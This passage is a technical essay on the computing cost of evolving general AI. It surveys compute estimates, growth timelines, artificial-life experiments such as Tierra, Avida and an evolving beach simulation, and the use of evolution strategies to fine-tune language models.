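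The largest estimate in the debate drops the idea of choosing a level of detail. A blogger called Meandering Moose counted atoms, on the grounds that evolution acts on DNA and that a true upper bound should include everything molecules do. He took 10¹⁰ people with 10²⁸ atoms each, multiplied by a million for other life and the environment, and allowed one operation per atom per second:

10¹⁰ × 10²⁸ × 10⁶ × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁶⁰ FLOP

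Ahuja and Schmidt point out that the factor of a million is unexplained and that one operation per atom is almost certainly too few, because atoms interact. But most of those atoms had nothing to do with intelligence. The figure is best read as an estimate of the computing power needed to repeat evolution without simplifying anything, which few people would insist on.

Shulman and Bostrom think a faithful copy of nature is unlikely to be the best place to evolve intelligence. An artificial setting that rewards abstract reasoning could need less computing power and work better. They also consider putting the evolving programs into robots, which would provide realistic physics without simulating it. But robots move in real time, so repeating important evolutionary developments might take millions of years.

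### Estimates from sunlight

Ahuja and Schmidt describe a method by Ege Erdil that starts from the energy available to the whole planet, about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year. Unlike counting animals and atoms, this does not require guesses about ancient populations.

Physics sets a minimum energy for computing. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

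E = k T ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 3 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of deep space, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²³ joules, so Earth's energy could pay for about 10⁴⁷ erasures a year. Erdil then made a series of rough deductions:

- two or three orders of magnitude because one arithmetic operation takes many erasures
- four or five because real physical systems waste energy
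- two or three because most sunlight plays no part in evolution
- two because Earth's surface is about a hundred times hotter than deep space

He was left with around 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years.

Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical minimum with the efficiency of a human. People probably get more computation from a joule than the average patch of land or sea does, so this should still give an upper bound. Their upper bounds are 1.7 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using the energy in a person's food and 6.1 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using the energy consumed by the brain. Their best guesses are about 2 × 10³⁷ and 9 × 10³⁷ FLOP, respectively.

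The change in efficiency alone cannot account for these numbers. A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on about 20 watts performs 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule. At that rate, a billion years of Earth's energy would be enough for 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP, about three million times the higher of the two bounds. The published figures must therefore include further reductions, and are only as reliable as those reductions.

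Energy is also an awkward guide to how much computing a simulation needs. Ahuja and Schmidt note that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself. A computer modelling a splash of water, for example, can use more energy than the splash. Their figures might limit how much computing animals did, but they do not limit how much would be needed to simulate the animals' world. The closeness of 6 × 10⁴⁰ to Cotra's 10⁴¹ is weak confirmation at best.

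### What a designer could leave out

All these totals assume that the simulation repeats evolution's waste. Natural selection favours traits that lead to more offspring, and intelligence often does not. A bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and in a deadly environment an animal may die before it benefits from what it learns. Much of the selection on Earth went into contests such as the one between parasites and immune systems. The same lethal mutations also kept recurring and killing their carriers.

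Cotra adds that animal populations were as large as their habitats could support, which is probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Intelligent animals also died by chance, for example by drowning, which made survival an unreliable test of intelligence. A designer could use smaller populations and tests less affected by chance, and might need much less than a lifetime of simulated brain activity to judge each candidate.

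Shulman and Bostrom believe that avoiding such waste could save many orders of magnitude of computation, but they found no good way to estimate how many. "For aught we know", they write, the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. These savings would reduce Cotra's total to 10³⁶, 10³¹ or 10¹⁶ FLOP. The K computer could perform 10¹⁶ FLOP in one second. The largest saving remains possible even though nobody has evolved general AI, because someone would first have to know which shortcuts to take. For the most computationally demanding neuron model in Shulman and Bostrom's range, a saving of 25 orders of magnitude would leave about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

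Much of the saving in computing power comes from selecting almost only for intelligence, usually by scoring the creatures or arranging the world as a series of tests. Undirected evolution can still leave out parasites and keep populations small, but it cannot guarantee that the most intelligent creatures reproduce. It should therefore need computing power closer to the unreduced totals, unless the designer finds a world in which intelligence reliably helps creatures reproduce. This is a real disadvantage of undirected evolution, the purest form of the idea, and people who cite the larger savings in its favour are wrongly including savings that come from directed selection.

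### How far away 10⁴¹ is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that one of the largest known training runs took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On Cotra's figures, the world's animals performed that much computation every fifty seconds. Ahuja and Schmidt made a similar comparison with GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Epoch's estimate. If computation were a good measure of progress towards intelligence, GPT-4 should be about as capable as the best nematode. It is far more capable, which is evidence that gradient training gets much more from each operation than evolution did. This gives no reason to think that an evolutionary run could succeed with as little computation as gradient training.

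The gap between the Epoch figure and 10⁴¹ FLOP is a factor of 2 × 10¹⁴. The computing power used in the largest training runs has recently grown about fivefold a year. If that continued, the time needed would be:

log(2 × 10¹⁴) / log 5 ≈ 20 years

A newer run that used five times as much computing power would bring the date forward by only a year. The pace of growth matters far more, as the last two columns of this table show. The slower pace, a factor of ten every 6.7 years, is Shulman and Bostrom's figure for ordinary computers and assumes that nobody spends more on each run.

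| What the estimate covers | Total (FLOP) | Years at fivefold growth a year | Years at the slower pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, less 10 orders of magnitude | 10³¹ | 6 | 29 |
| Cotra, less 5 orders of magnitude | 10³⁶ | 13 | 62 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, higher upper bound | 6 × 10⁴⁰ | 20 | 94 |
| Cotra, animal brains only | 10⁴¹ | 20 | 96 |
| Erdil, from Earth's energy | 10⁴⁵ | 26 | 123 |
| A modest graphics card for every worm | 10⁴⁸ | 30 | 143 |
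| Shulman and Bostrom, most detailed neurons | 4 × 10⁵¹ | 36 | 167 |
| Meandering Moose, every atom | 10⁶⁰ | 48 | 223 |

Twenty years of fivefold growth is hard to believe. At the slower pace, better chips would supply a factor of about a thousand in that time, so spending would have to rise by a factor of about 2 × 10¹¹ to provide the rest. A training run that costs a hundred million dollars today would then cost 2 × 10¹⁹ dollars, more than a hundred thousand times what the world economy produces in a year. Companies can multiply a small budget quickly for a while, but not once it becomes a noticeable share of world output.

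Electricity is another limit. Current AI chips do around 10¹² operations per joule, so 10⁴¹ FLOP would take about 10²⁹ joules, or 25,000 times Erdil's yearly energy budget for the planet. Landauer's principle leaves room for chips to become more efficient, perhaps by a factor of a million at room temperature on Erdil's assumption about erasures per operation. Physics therefore does not rule out the project, but today's technology could not come close to running it at any price.

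The running time is also hard to shorten, because parents have to live before their children do, so a simulator cannot run all the generations at once. To fit a billion years into one year, it would have to finish a simulated second every nanosecond, and light travels only thirty centimetres in a nanosecond. Distant regions can run separately for a while, but the processors within each region still have to exchange results. A commenter in the discussion of *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* conceded that communication delays would probably stretch the run to decades, even with enough computing power.

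The summary of Cotra's report on the blog Cold Takes is more hopeful. If models keep growing and becoming more efficient at the rates she estimated, even the evolution anchor will probably become affordable this century. This is partly because Cotra expects better algorithms to reduce the computation required. But those improvements come from training neural networks, and critics in the same forum discussion doubted that the computation needed to simulate a world would fall as quickly.

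### Which uncertainty matters most

Whether nervous systems are 600 million or a billion years old barely matters, since it changes the total by less than a factor of two. Cotra's range for the worm population spans a factor of a hundred. The total varies by about ten orders of magnitude depending on how much detail each neuron needs, though a designer content with ordinary artificial networks can use the low end of that range.

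The size of the savings matters most, because the difference between 5 and 25 orders of magnitude is larger than the whole gap between a present training run and Cotra's total. Shulman and Bostrom say that the argument from evolutionary algorithms depends crucially on their size. It depends in turn on how rich the world must be, since many of the savings come from simplifying the world, and intelligence is no use in a world that is too simple. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about fifteen hours looking for the least detailed world that could produce intelligent life, and gave up without working out how small the planet could be, how many species it needed or which quiet periods of history a designer could skip. Unlike better estimates of ancient worm populations, experiments with small worlds might answer these questions, if they show how much more capable the creatures become as computing power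 grows.

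## What goalless selection has produced in simulated worlds

Researchers have run small evolving worlds since about 1990. These worlds all used far too little computing power to settle whether a run on the scale of Earth's history would work, but they show what selection tends to produce when nobody sets it a goal, and where it tends to stop.

### Tierra and its parasites

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, one of the first such worlds. Ray, an ecologist, began with an organism that could already copy itself. He hoped its descendants would diversify as animals did in the Cambrian explosion, when dozens of major animal groups appeared in a short time.

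In Tierra, which has no landscape or bodies, each organism is a program in a language of 32 simple instructions. The organisms live in a shared memory with room for about 60,000 instructions, and processor time serves as their food. To reproduce, a program finds its own beginning and end, gets a free block of that length from the system and copies itself into it one instruction at a time. Random bit flips supply the mutations. Once the memory is 80 per cent full, a routine that Ray called the reaper starts deleting programs, mostly old ones and ones that keep making errors.

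Ray designed the language himself because almost any random change breaks ordinary machine code. He also kept the organisms inside a simulated computer so that evolution could not produce a virus that could run on real machines.

Ray wrote only one organism by hand, an 80-instruction program that could do nothing except copy itself. *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* traces one kind of parasite to a single flipped bit in this ancestor. In the ancestor's code, the pattern 1100 marks the start of the copying routine, and 1110 marks the end of the whole program. The flipped bit turns the first pattern into the second, so when the program measures its own length, it finds the end marker after 45 instructions. Its offspring get only those 45 and lack the copying routine. They can still reproduce because Tierra lets organisms run one another's code, though not overwrite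 it. When one of the offspring calls the missing routine, the system searches the nearby memory and finds it in a full-length neighbour. The parasite cannot reproduce without this host, but it takes less time to copy than the host does.

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run, and an arms race followed. Some 79-instruction hosts resisted them, but then a 51-instruction parasite evolved that could use these hosts. Hyper-parasites evolved next. A parasite that ran a hyper-parasite's code lost control of its processor, which copied the hyper-parasite from then on. This drove the parasites extinct and left a population of close relatives. Some of these evolved into a shorter form that could reproduce only beside others of its kind. Cheats 27 instructions long then settled between the cooperating neighbours and captured their processors. The sequence took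 about a billion instructions.

Nobody had programmed any of these relationships. Ray argued that selection by a designer's criteria could never be as creative as selection among organisms that adapt to one another, because such organisms "invent their own fitness functions". He also found that parasites helped to keep a community varied. With mutation switched off, he put hosts of twenty sizes into one memory, and after 30 million instructions only eight sizes remained. When he added a parasite and ran the experiment again, sixteen sizes remained, including the parasite's.

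Ray still influenced the outcome through how he shared out processor time. Giving every organism an equal slice favours short programs, and he studied the ecology in detail only in worlds that favoured short programs.

### Where Tierra levelled off

In those worlds, evolution cut the ancestor's 80 instructions to as few as 22 and reproduction from 839 processor steps to 146, and then progress stopped. Other runs stuck at 27 or 30 instructions, however long Ray left them going. Since another population had got down to 22, one stuck at 30 had reached a local optimum, a design that small changes do not improve even though a better one exists.

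In a run of 15 billion instructions, a more intricate technique evolved, which programmers call unrolling a loop. The ancestor copied one instruction, checked whether it had finished and jumped back to copy the next. Its descendant copied three instructions between checks. Ray thought no sober programmer would have written the code in that style, but it worked, although all it improved was the copying.

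Ray also tried worlds that favoured neither long nor short programs. Organisms of about the ancestor's length dominated these worlds, with little change, for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Organisms 400 to 800 instructions long then replaced them within another one or two million executed instructions. The most common lengths kept changing within that range, but Ray had not seen a community leave it.

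In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish measured complexity in a size-neutral run and found no increase, although the organisms' programs grew longer. Interim results in *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* suggest that most of Tierra's diversity appears near the start of a run. Each finding comes from a single run, but both agree with Ray's account of long periods without much change.

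### Avida and the value of partial success

An organism in Tierra gains nothing from solving a problem unless the solution helps it to reproduce. Avida, a later world of self-copying programs, adds rewards for solving certain problems. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used Avida to study how complex features can evolve from ancestors that lacked them.

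Each of their populations began as 3,600 identical programs with 50 instructions, of which 15 handled reproduction and 35 did nothing. The organisms could read strings of 32 bits. An organism that correctly computed any of nine logic functions ran faster from then on, and so reproduced sooner. The easiest functions doubled its speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. Avida's language has only one logical operation, and EQU requires using it at least five times, plus other instructions to move intermediate results. The shortest EQU program the team could write by hand had 19 instructions.

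| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler eight | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The 50 populations in the last row failed even though they tried more genomes, about 21 million each on average compared with 12 million in the first row.

No particular simpler function was essential for EQU to evolve. Lenski and colleagues withdrew the reward for one or two of the eight simpler functions, in all 36 possible combinations, and EQU evolved at least once under each. But in the populations where all nine functions were rewarded, every organism that gave rise to EQU could already perform at least four simpler functions, and typically seven.

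The team followed one successful lineage step by step. EQU appeared at the 111th genetic change and depended on 35 of the organism's 60 instructions, 22 of which also served simpler functions. Eighteen of the changes had made the organism less fit. The change just before EQU disabled one of the simplest functions and cut fitness by more than half. But when the team reversed that change in the organism that could perform EQU, the organism could no longer perform it.

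Barton and Zuidema (2003), in *Evolution*, found such backward steps less surprising than they may seem. A mutation that reduces fitness by a fraction *s* lasts for about 1/*s* generations before selection removes it. If it arises at rate μ₁, and a second mutation that makes the pair useful arises at rate μ₂, evolution picks up such pairs at a rate of roughly:

μ₁μ₂ / *s*

Avida's rate of one copying error per 400 instructions is high enough for evolution to cross small gaps fairly often. Most real organisms mutate too rarely at any one place in the genome for this. The designer of a simulated world can therefore help evolution cross such gaps by raising the mutation rate, but only up to a limit, since Ray's communities often died out when mutations hit half or more of the individuals in each generation.

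Avida's rewards give evolution some direction, because people chose the nine functions and how much to reward each one. Lenski and colleagues expected readers to object that they had "stacked the deck", and replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps. This is a good answer for biology, but someone building a world to evolve general AI has to reward partial success without knowing what the steps towards general intelligence are. Even with every reward in place, more than half of the Avida populations never evolved EQU.

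### A string of 100 bits

A toy problem shows why intermediate rewards matter. Suppose a program has to find one particular string of 100 bits. It starts with a random string. On each trial it makes a copy, flips each bit of the copy with a probability of 1 in 100, and keeps the copy unless it scores worse than the original.

First, let the score be the number of correct bits. If *k* bits are wrong, a trial can improve the string by correcting one of them and leaving the other 99 bits alone. The probability of this is:

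*k* × (1/100) × (99/100)⁹⁹ ≈ *k* / (100e)

So the next improvement takes about 100e/*k* trials. A random string has about 50 wrong bits, and the waits for correcting them one by one add up to:

100e × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50) ≈ 1,220 trials

For a string of *n* bits, the usual approximation is e·*n*·ln *n*, which gives roughly 1,250 when *n* is 100.

If only the complete string counts, a string with 99 correct bits scores no better than one with none. Selection then can't favor partial progress, and the search needs on the order of 2¹⁰⁰ trials, or about 10³⁰, which would take some 40 trillion years at a billion trials a second. Doubling the length of the string raises the number of trials to about 2,900 when each correct bit counts and to about 10⁶⁰ when only the complete string does.

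Most real problems fall somewhere between these extremes. Avida's populations had intermediate rewards but sometimes had to lose fitness before they could reach the next one. In an undirected world, the number of surviving offspring replaces the score, and the same arithmetic applies. The beach in Bejjani and colleagues' study suits evolution because a creature benefits from partial success. One that goes a few cells ashore and gets back has eaten a little more than its neighbours.

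### The beach at full scale

Bejjani and colleagues offered no reward for any task. Their largest world had 1,024 by 1,024 cells and over 60,000 creatures, each with its own network of roughly 10,000 to 25,000 weights. Most runs lasted 2 million steps unless the population died out first. They cite two comparable earlier simulators, JaxLife and Neural MMO, whose experiments involved at most 256 and 128 agents respectively.

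The team counted a population as having learned to forage inland when the food lying on dry land fell by at least 10 per cent from its peak. They ran the beach four times at each size, with and without a compass:

| World (cells) | Starting population | Compass: foraged inland | Compass: died out | No compass: foraged inland | No compass: died out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 1 of 4 | 0 |
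| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

A larger batch of 192 runs confirmed the effect of world size. Populations in 128 by 128 worlds died out at about 25 times the rate of those in 512 by 512 worlds, and learned to forage inland at about a sixth of the rate. But the first wave of foraging removed a smaller share of the food on land in the largest worlds, an average of 14 per cent, compared with 45 per cent in 256 by 256 worlds.

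Bejjani and colleagues compared four worlds of 512 by 512 with 64 worlds of 128 by 128, which cover the same total area. All four large populations learned to forage inland and survived, while many of the small ones died out, so a large world does not simply behave like an average of many small ones. The difference may still have a fairly simple explanation. If a small world has a one in four chance of producing an inland forager, sixteen of them joined to make a large one have a 99 per cent chance of producing at least one, and its descendants can then spread into the rest. The team gives a similar explanation, that more creatures try more mutations and that variety lasts longer because a successful mutant takes time to spread across a large map. Walsman also told John that a larger population is less likely to be wiped out by something that goes wrong early on.

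The team concludes that some behaviours appear only in sufficiently large worlds. The best support comes from creatures with very small networks, which all died out in 256 by 256 worlds but consistently foraged inland in 512 by 512 worlds. However, creatures with the standard network and a compass evolved to forage inland in two of the four smallest worlds. For them, scale mostly affected how reliably the behaviour appeared.

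Vision mattered in a different map, an ocean where creatures could attack each other. Some could see a patch of seven by seven cells around them, while others had only a compass and a sense of what was in their own cell. At 512 by 512, the sighted creatures spent 53 per cent of their actions eating and 26 per cent moving, against 40 and 42 per cent for the blind ones. Their advantage in numbers grew with the size of the world:

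| World (cells) | Sighted creatures per 1,000 cells | Blind creatures per 1,000 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 60 | 22 |
| 512 × 512 | 62 | 28 |
| 256 × 256 | 64 | 38 |
| 128 × 128 | 67 | 52 |

But the gap widened because blind populations did worse in larger oceans. Sighted populations were no denser there and used the available food no better.

The evidence on hunting is harder to interpret. Sighted creatures attacked rarely and made about 0.75 kills per attack at every ocean size. Blind creatures made only 0.24 kills per attack in the largest ocean but 0.85 in the smallest. The higher rate is unlikely to reflect skill, because one attack hits every creature in a three-by-three area and blind creatures tended to gather in crowds. Bejjani and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the cause of the blind creatures' high kill rates hard to determine.

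They also varied the set-up to see which choices affected the results:

- **Starting population.** Anything from 128 to 8,192 creatures led to similar results at 256 by 256, because within 50,000 steps the food supply had brought every population to a similar size.
- **Food.** Putting food in half of the cells at the start instead of a sixteenth raised the average peak population from about 1,600 to 5,400. Inland foraging became more consistent and extinction rarer.
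- **Network size.** Populations with a deeper network of about 78,000 weights died out in half of the runs at 256 by 256, though they did well at 512 by 512. The team suspects that larger networks take longer to search.
- **Range of vision.** Seeing three by three cells was not much better than blindness, and seeing nine by nine was no better than seven by seven. A creature without memory can do little with the sight of something far away.

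The last two results are the most relevant to intelligence. Larger brains and longer sight brought little benefit in these worlds, so selection for them was weak.

### From foraging to general intelligence

The beach creatures cannot learn, because their weights are fixed at birth. They therefore fall short of even the simplest form of general AI, which *Towards a framework for the evolution of artificial general intelligence* (Pontes-Filho and Nichele, 2019) defines as the ability to keep learning and adapting as the environment changes and becomes more complex.

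Pontes-Filho and Nichele propose evolving a brain's wiring and its learning rules, but setting the strengths of its connections at random in every newborn, so that it cannot rely on inherited habits. In one of their test worlds, a creature should eat when it sees white and avoid black, until the colors swap meanings and it has to learn again. This approach aims more directly at general intelligence, but it gives up goalless selection because it uses a creature's lifespan as its fitness score.

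The gap in computing power is also enormous. At about 45,000 operations per creature per step, 63,000 creatures over 2 million steps need about 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, some 25 orders of magnitude below Cotra's estimate for all the animal brains in history. A modern AI chip could in principle do that much arithmetic in a few seconds, yet the largest ocean runs took about 14 hours on one. Presumably most of the time went on updating the world and fetching a separate set of weights for every creature. This gives some support to Sempere's objection that an estimate based on brains alone leaves out much of the computing required.

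With a gap that large, the lack of anything like an octopus on the beach is weak evidence that evolution could never produce one, and foraging doesn't show that it could. Walsman's team wants to find out what a world and its creatures need for particular behaviours to emerge, and is not trying to engineer AI in the near term. It is now extending the simulation across many chips.

A world whose creatures kept acquiring new abilities throughout a run would be stronger evidence. So far, this has not happened on the beach. In the 256 by 256 run that Bejjani and colleagues describe in detail, the inland foragers had cleared the beach by 200,000 steps, and the population then stayed largely stable for the remaining 1.8 million. In a larger world, food later built up again at the ends of the beach, and groups of creatures evolved the same behaviour a second time.

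### Why the novelty stops

Tierra and the beach are typical in this respect. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) wrote in *Open-endedness*, an essay for the technology publisher O'Reilly, that evolutionary algorithms had become better at solving particular problems, but that "the open-ended inventiveness of nature is still nowhere in sight". The problem persisted in Genesis, the 2026 platform without a fitness score, which relied on an archive of old genomes to restore novelty when it ran low.

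One explanation is that a simple world runs out of things worth doing. This is true of Avida by design, because it has only nine functions to learn. The lineage the team followed had all nine by its 306th genetic change. If the same is true of the beach, running it for longer would waste computing power, and the designer should make the world richer instead.

But this explanation does not fit Tierra's stuck populations. Those that stopped at 30 instructions could have gained by getting shorter, but small mutations did not get them there. In such cases the search has failed to find improvements that are still possible in that world, and the remedy would be more variety, whether from larger populations, more mutation or a reward for novelty.

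Ray's theory is that organisms drive each other's evolution. The physical world in Tierra rewards only efficient copying, so most of the interesting evolution came from organisms exploiting each other. He expected this process to sustain itself, as each new organism created opportunities for others. Standish's measurements do not support that hope, and Ray's hyper-parasites suggest one way the process can fail. They drove the parasites extinct and left a much more uniform population.

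The design of the creatures can also limit what selection produces. Ray's first attempt at an evolvable language succeeded, so he did not know which of its features mattered. He planned to add sexual reproduction and multicellular organisms. The limit is easier to identify on the beach, where a creature's network has a fixed size and no memory, and mutation changes only the weights. Selection could not produce a creature there that remembers where it has been.

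The most hopeful explanation is that the runs have been too small and too short. It is hard to refute, because someone can always ask for a bigger run. Two of Ray's runs give a rough idea of the effect of extra time. One lasted 526 million instructions and produced organisms of 366 different lengths. Another lasted almost five times as long and produced 1,180, about three times as many. New lengths kept appearing, though more slowly, and a new length need not mean a new ability. Standish similarly notes that most people equate open-ended evolution with growing complexity, although the two may differ.

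Bejjani and colleagues' experiments test the effect of size more directly. Their largest beach had 256 times the area and starting population of their smallest, with the same rules and creature design. Foraging became much more reliable in the largest world, but creatures with a compass showed few behaviours there that had not already appeared in the smallest. On the beach, at least, the simplicity of the world and the design of the creatures seem to limit evolution more than population size does.

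## How engineers speed up evolution by adding direction

On the beach, selection depends only on how many children each creature has. Engineers who want results sooner add direction, meaning information about which changes to try, which to keep or which problem to set next. This information usually comes from a score that a programmer wrote or, more recently, from a language model trained on human writing. The people who supplied the information therefore deserve part of the credit for a quick result.

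### One number per trial

Suppose someone did write a score for the beach creature, such as the amount of food it eats in a thousand steps. A mutation changes all 22,465 of its weights at once, so if the score rises by two, an experimenter can't tell from the score which changes helped, which did harm and which made no difference. Finding out by changing one weight at a time would take 22,466 trials, including one for the unaltered creature.

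Gradient training gets the same information from one backward pass through the network, called backpropagation. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, estimate that leaving out this pass saves about two thirds of the computation, so a trial with a gradient takes about as much computation as three without one. For the beach creature, gradient training therefore needs the computation of about 3 trials instead of 22,466. That is roughly 7,500 times less, and the advantage grows with every weight added.

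Backpropagation, however, works only if every step from the weights to the score is smooth. A creature either eats a piece of food or doesn't, and the simulator's rules lie outside the network, so backpropagation cannot calculate how a weight affects the amount of food eaten. Reinforcement learning gets around this by adding randomness to the creature's actions and making the actions that led to higher scores more likely. Evolution strategies, a family of methods from the 1960s, add the randomness to the weights instead.

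### Averaging the mutations

A simple evolutionary algorithm keeps the best mutants and throws the rest away. The version of evolution strategies that Salimans and colleagues used learns from all of them, by averaging the mutations after weighting each one by its score:

θ(new) = θ + α · (1 / nσ) · Σ Fᵢ εᵢ

- θ is the list of the network's current weights.
- εᵢ is the i-th mutation, a list of random numbers as long as θ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1.
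- σ sets the size of the mutations.
- Fᵢ is the score of the mutant θ + σεᵢ.
- n is the number of mutants, and α controls how far the weights move.

A network with only two weights, *a* and *b*, is enough to show one step. Let both start at zero, and let the score be 10 − (*a* − 3)² − (*b* − 1)². The best weights are 3 and 1, but the algorithm has no access to the formula and can only try weights and record their scores. With σ = 0.1, and four tidy mutations in place of random ones, the trials come out like this:

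| Mutation ε | Weights tried | Score F | F × ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.78 | (0.78, 0.78) |
| (−1, −1) | (−0.1, −0.1) | −0.82 | (0.82, 0.82) |
| (1, −1) | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.38 | (0.38, −0.38) |
| (−1, 1) | (−0.1, 0.1) | −0.42 | (0.42, −0.42) |

The last column adds up to (2.4, 0.8). Dividing by nσ = 0.4 gives (6, 2), which is the exact gradient at the starting point. With α = 0.1, the weights move to (0.6, 0.2), and the score rises from 0 to 3.6.

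The first two mutations alone would have given (8, 8), which overstates how much *b* should change. A pair of opposite mutations measures the slope along only one line. Two lines are enough for two weights, but the beach creature has 22,465 independent directions.

The match is exact here because the score is a simple quadratic. With a rougher score, the average estimates the gradient of a blurred version, in which each point takes the mean value of its surroundings. This blurring lets the method work on all-or-nothing outcomes such as eating.

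The method gets its direction from a hand-written scoring function, and averaging across the mutants turns their scores into an approximate gradient. Apart from the random sampling, it has little in common with a population of competing lineages, because it keeps a single parent and discards each mutant after using its score.

### From walking robots to language models

In 2017, Salimans and colleagues, then at OpenAI, sped up evolution by spreading the work across many processors. They gave every processor the same random seeds, so each could reconstruct the others' mutations and had to send out only a score. With 1,440 processor cores, they trained a simulated humanoid to walk in 10 minutes, compared with 11 hours on one 18-core machine. Some of their humanoids walked sideways or backwards, which the rival gradient method never produced. The method beat published results from a standard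 reinforcement-learning algorithm on 23 of 51 Atari games and did worse on the other 28, using about three times as much game footage.

Those networks were small, and most researchers assumed the approach would be hopeless for models with billions of weights. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used it to change every weight in language models of up to 8 billion weights, with only 30 mutants per step. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

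Across seven models, evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, while GRPO raised it by about 21. GRPO is a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and gradient steps make the better ones more likely.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on two small models with the same code for evolution strategies but a different implementation of GRPO. GRPO came out ahead in seven of eight tests. The two studies overlap on Countdown:

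| Model | Study | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

The two studies' results differ mostly on GRPO, which is far more accurate in the second. Abdi and colleagues suggest that the implementation, the settings or the way of measuring accuracy may explain the difference. Until the cause is known, the large wins for evolution strategies in the first study look more like evidence that its version of GRPO was weak than that evolution strategies are superior. The finding that evolution strategies work at all on models of this size is more secure.

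Abdi and colleagues also found that as evolution strategies continued to train the Qwen model on Countdown, its score on an unrelated test of common sense fell by about 10 per cent from its best result, while the score of the version trained with GRPO stayed stable. Evolution strategies had moved the weights about a thousand times further than GRPO had.

In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) doubt that moving the weights a long way is itself what causes forgetting. They found that a small share of the larger weight changes accounted for the improvement, and that models largely kept their other abilities under suitable settings. They attribute the earlier forgetting to overfitting on small training sets, and Abdi and colleagues did train on only 200 examples per task.

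They also found that GRPO was better at raising a model's chance of solving a problem on its first try, while evolution strategies were better at raising its chance of solving it at least once in 16 or 32 tries. In 15 of 18 comparisons, training with GRPO on easy problems left models scoring lower on both of those measures than before training.

### Thirty mutants or a million

That 30 mutants are enough is odd. If n random mutations probe a model with *d* weights, and the score changes smoothly, the cosine of the angle between the averaged step and the true gradient is about:

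√(n / (n + *d*))

With 30 mutants and 7 billion weights, this comes to 0.000065, so only about one part in 15,000 of the step's length is in the right direction. The rest is noise, which would explain why the weights move so far and why Ba and colleagues could ignore most of the changes.

The noise must be mostly harmless, or the models would stop working. Salimans and colleagues had given a reason to expect this. If every input to a simple model appears twice, the number of weights doubles but the problem gets no harder, because difficulty depends on how many directions affect the score. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) cites evidence that in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, the score curves much in only a few directions. Ba and colleagues even found that larger models needed smaller populations.

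A model that has already learned from a vast amount of text gets that convenient shape from gradient training. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model without gradients, starting from random weights, to predict text one character at a time. They found that large populations were critical, and their largest had 1,048,576 mutants.

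They could use so many because of a shortcut called EGGROLL. A layer of a network is a grid of weights, and a full mutation of a 4,096 by 4,096 grid takes nearly 17 million random numbers. EGGROLL draws one random column and one random row, a total of 8,192 numbers, and multiplies them to fill the grid. All the mutants share the original weights, so a graphics chip can do most of the arithmetic for the whole population at once. For models with billions of weights, this made training with large populations about a hundred times faster. Averaging over many mutants also restores the variety that any single one lacks. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that at this width the shortcut adds only 0.098 per cent to the sampling noise, if the score is close to linear near the current weights. They also halved the number of trials per mutation. In tests with equal training time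 on models of up to 14 billion weights, their version did better in 11 of 14 settings and was never significantly worse.

With the largest population, Sarkar and colleagues' text model reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte (about one character), compared with 3.58 for a network trained by gradients. But training it took about 180 times as many hours on graphics chips. The comparison also slightly favors evolution, because the other network used plain gradient descent rather than the more effective variants that language-model developers normally use.

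When Sarkar and colleagues started instead from a finished model with 14 billion weights, 12 hours on 32 chips raised its accuracy from 13 to 30 per cent on one set of competition mathematics problems, from 7 to 33 per cent on another, and only from 11 to 13 per cent on a third.

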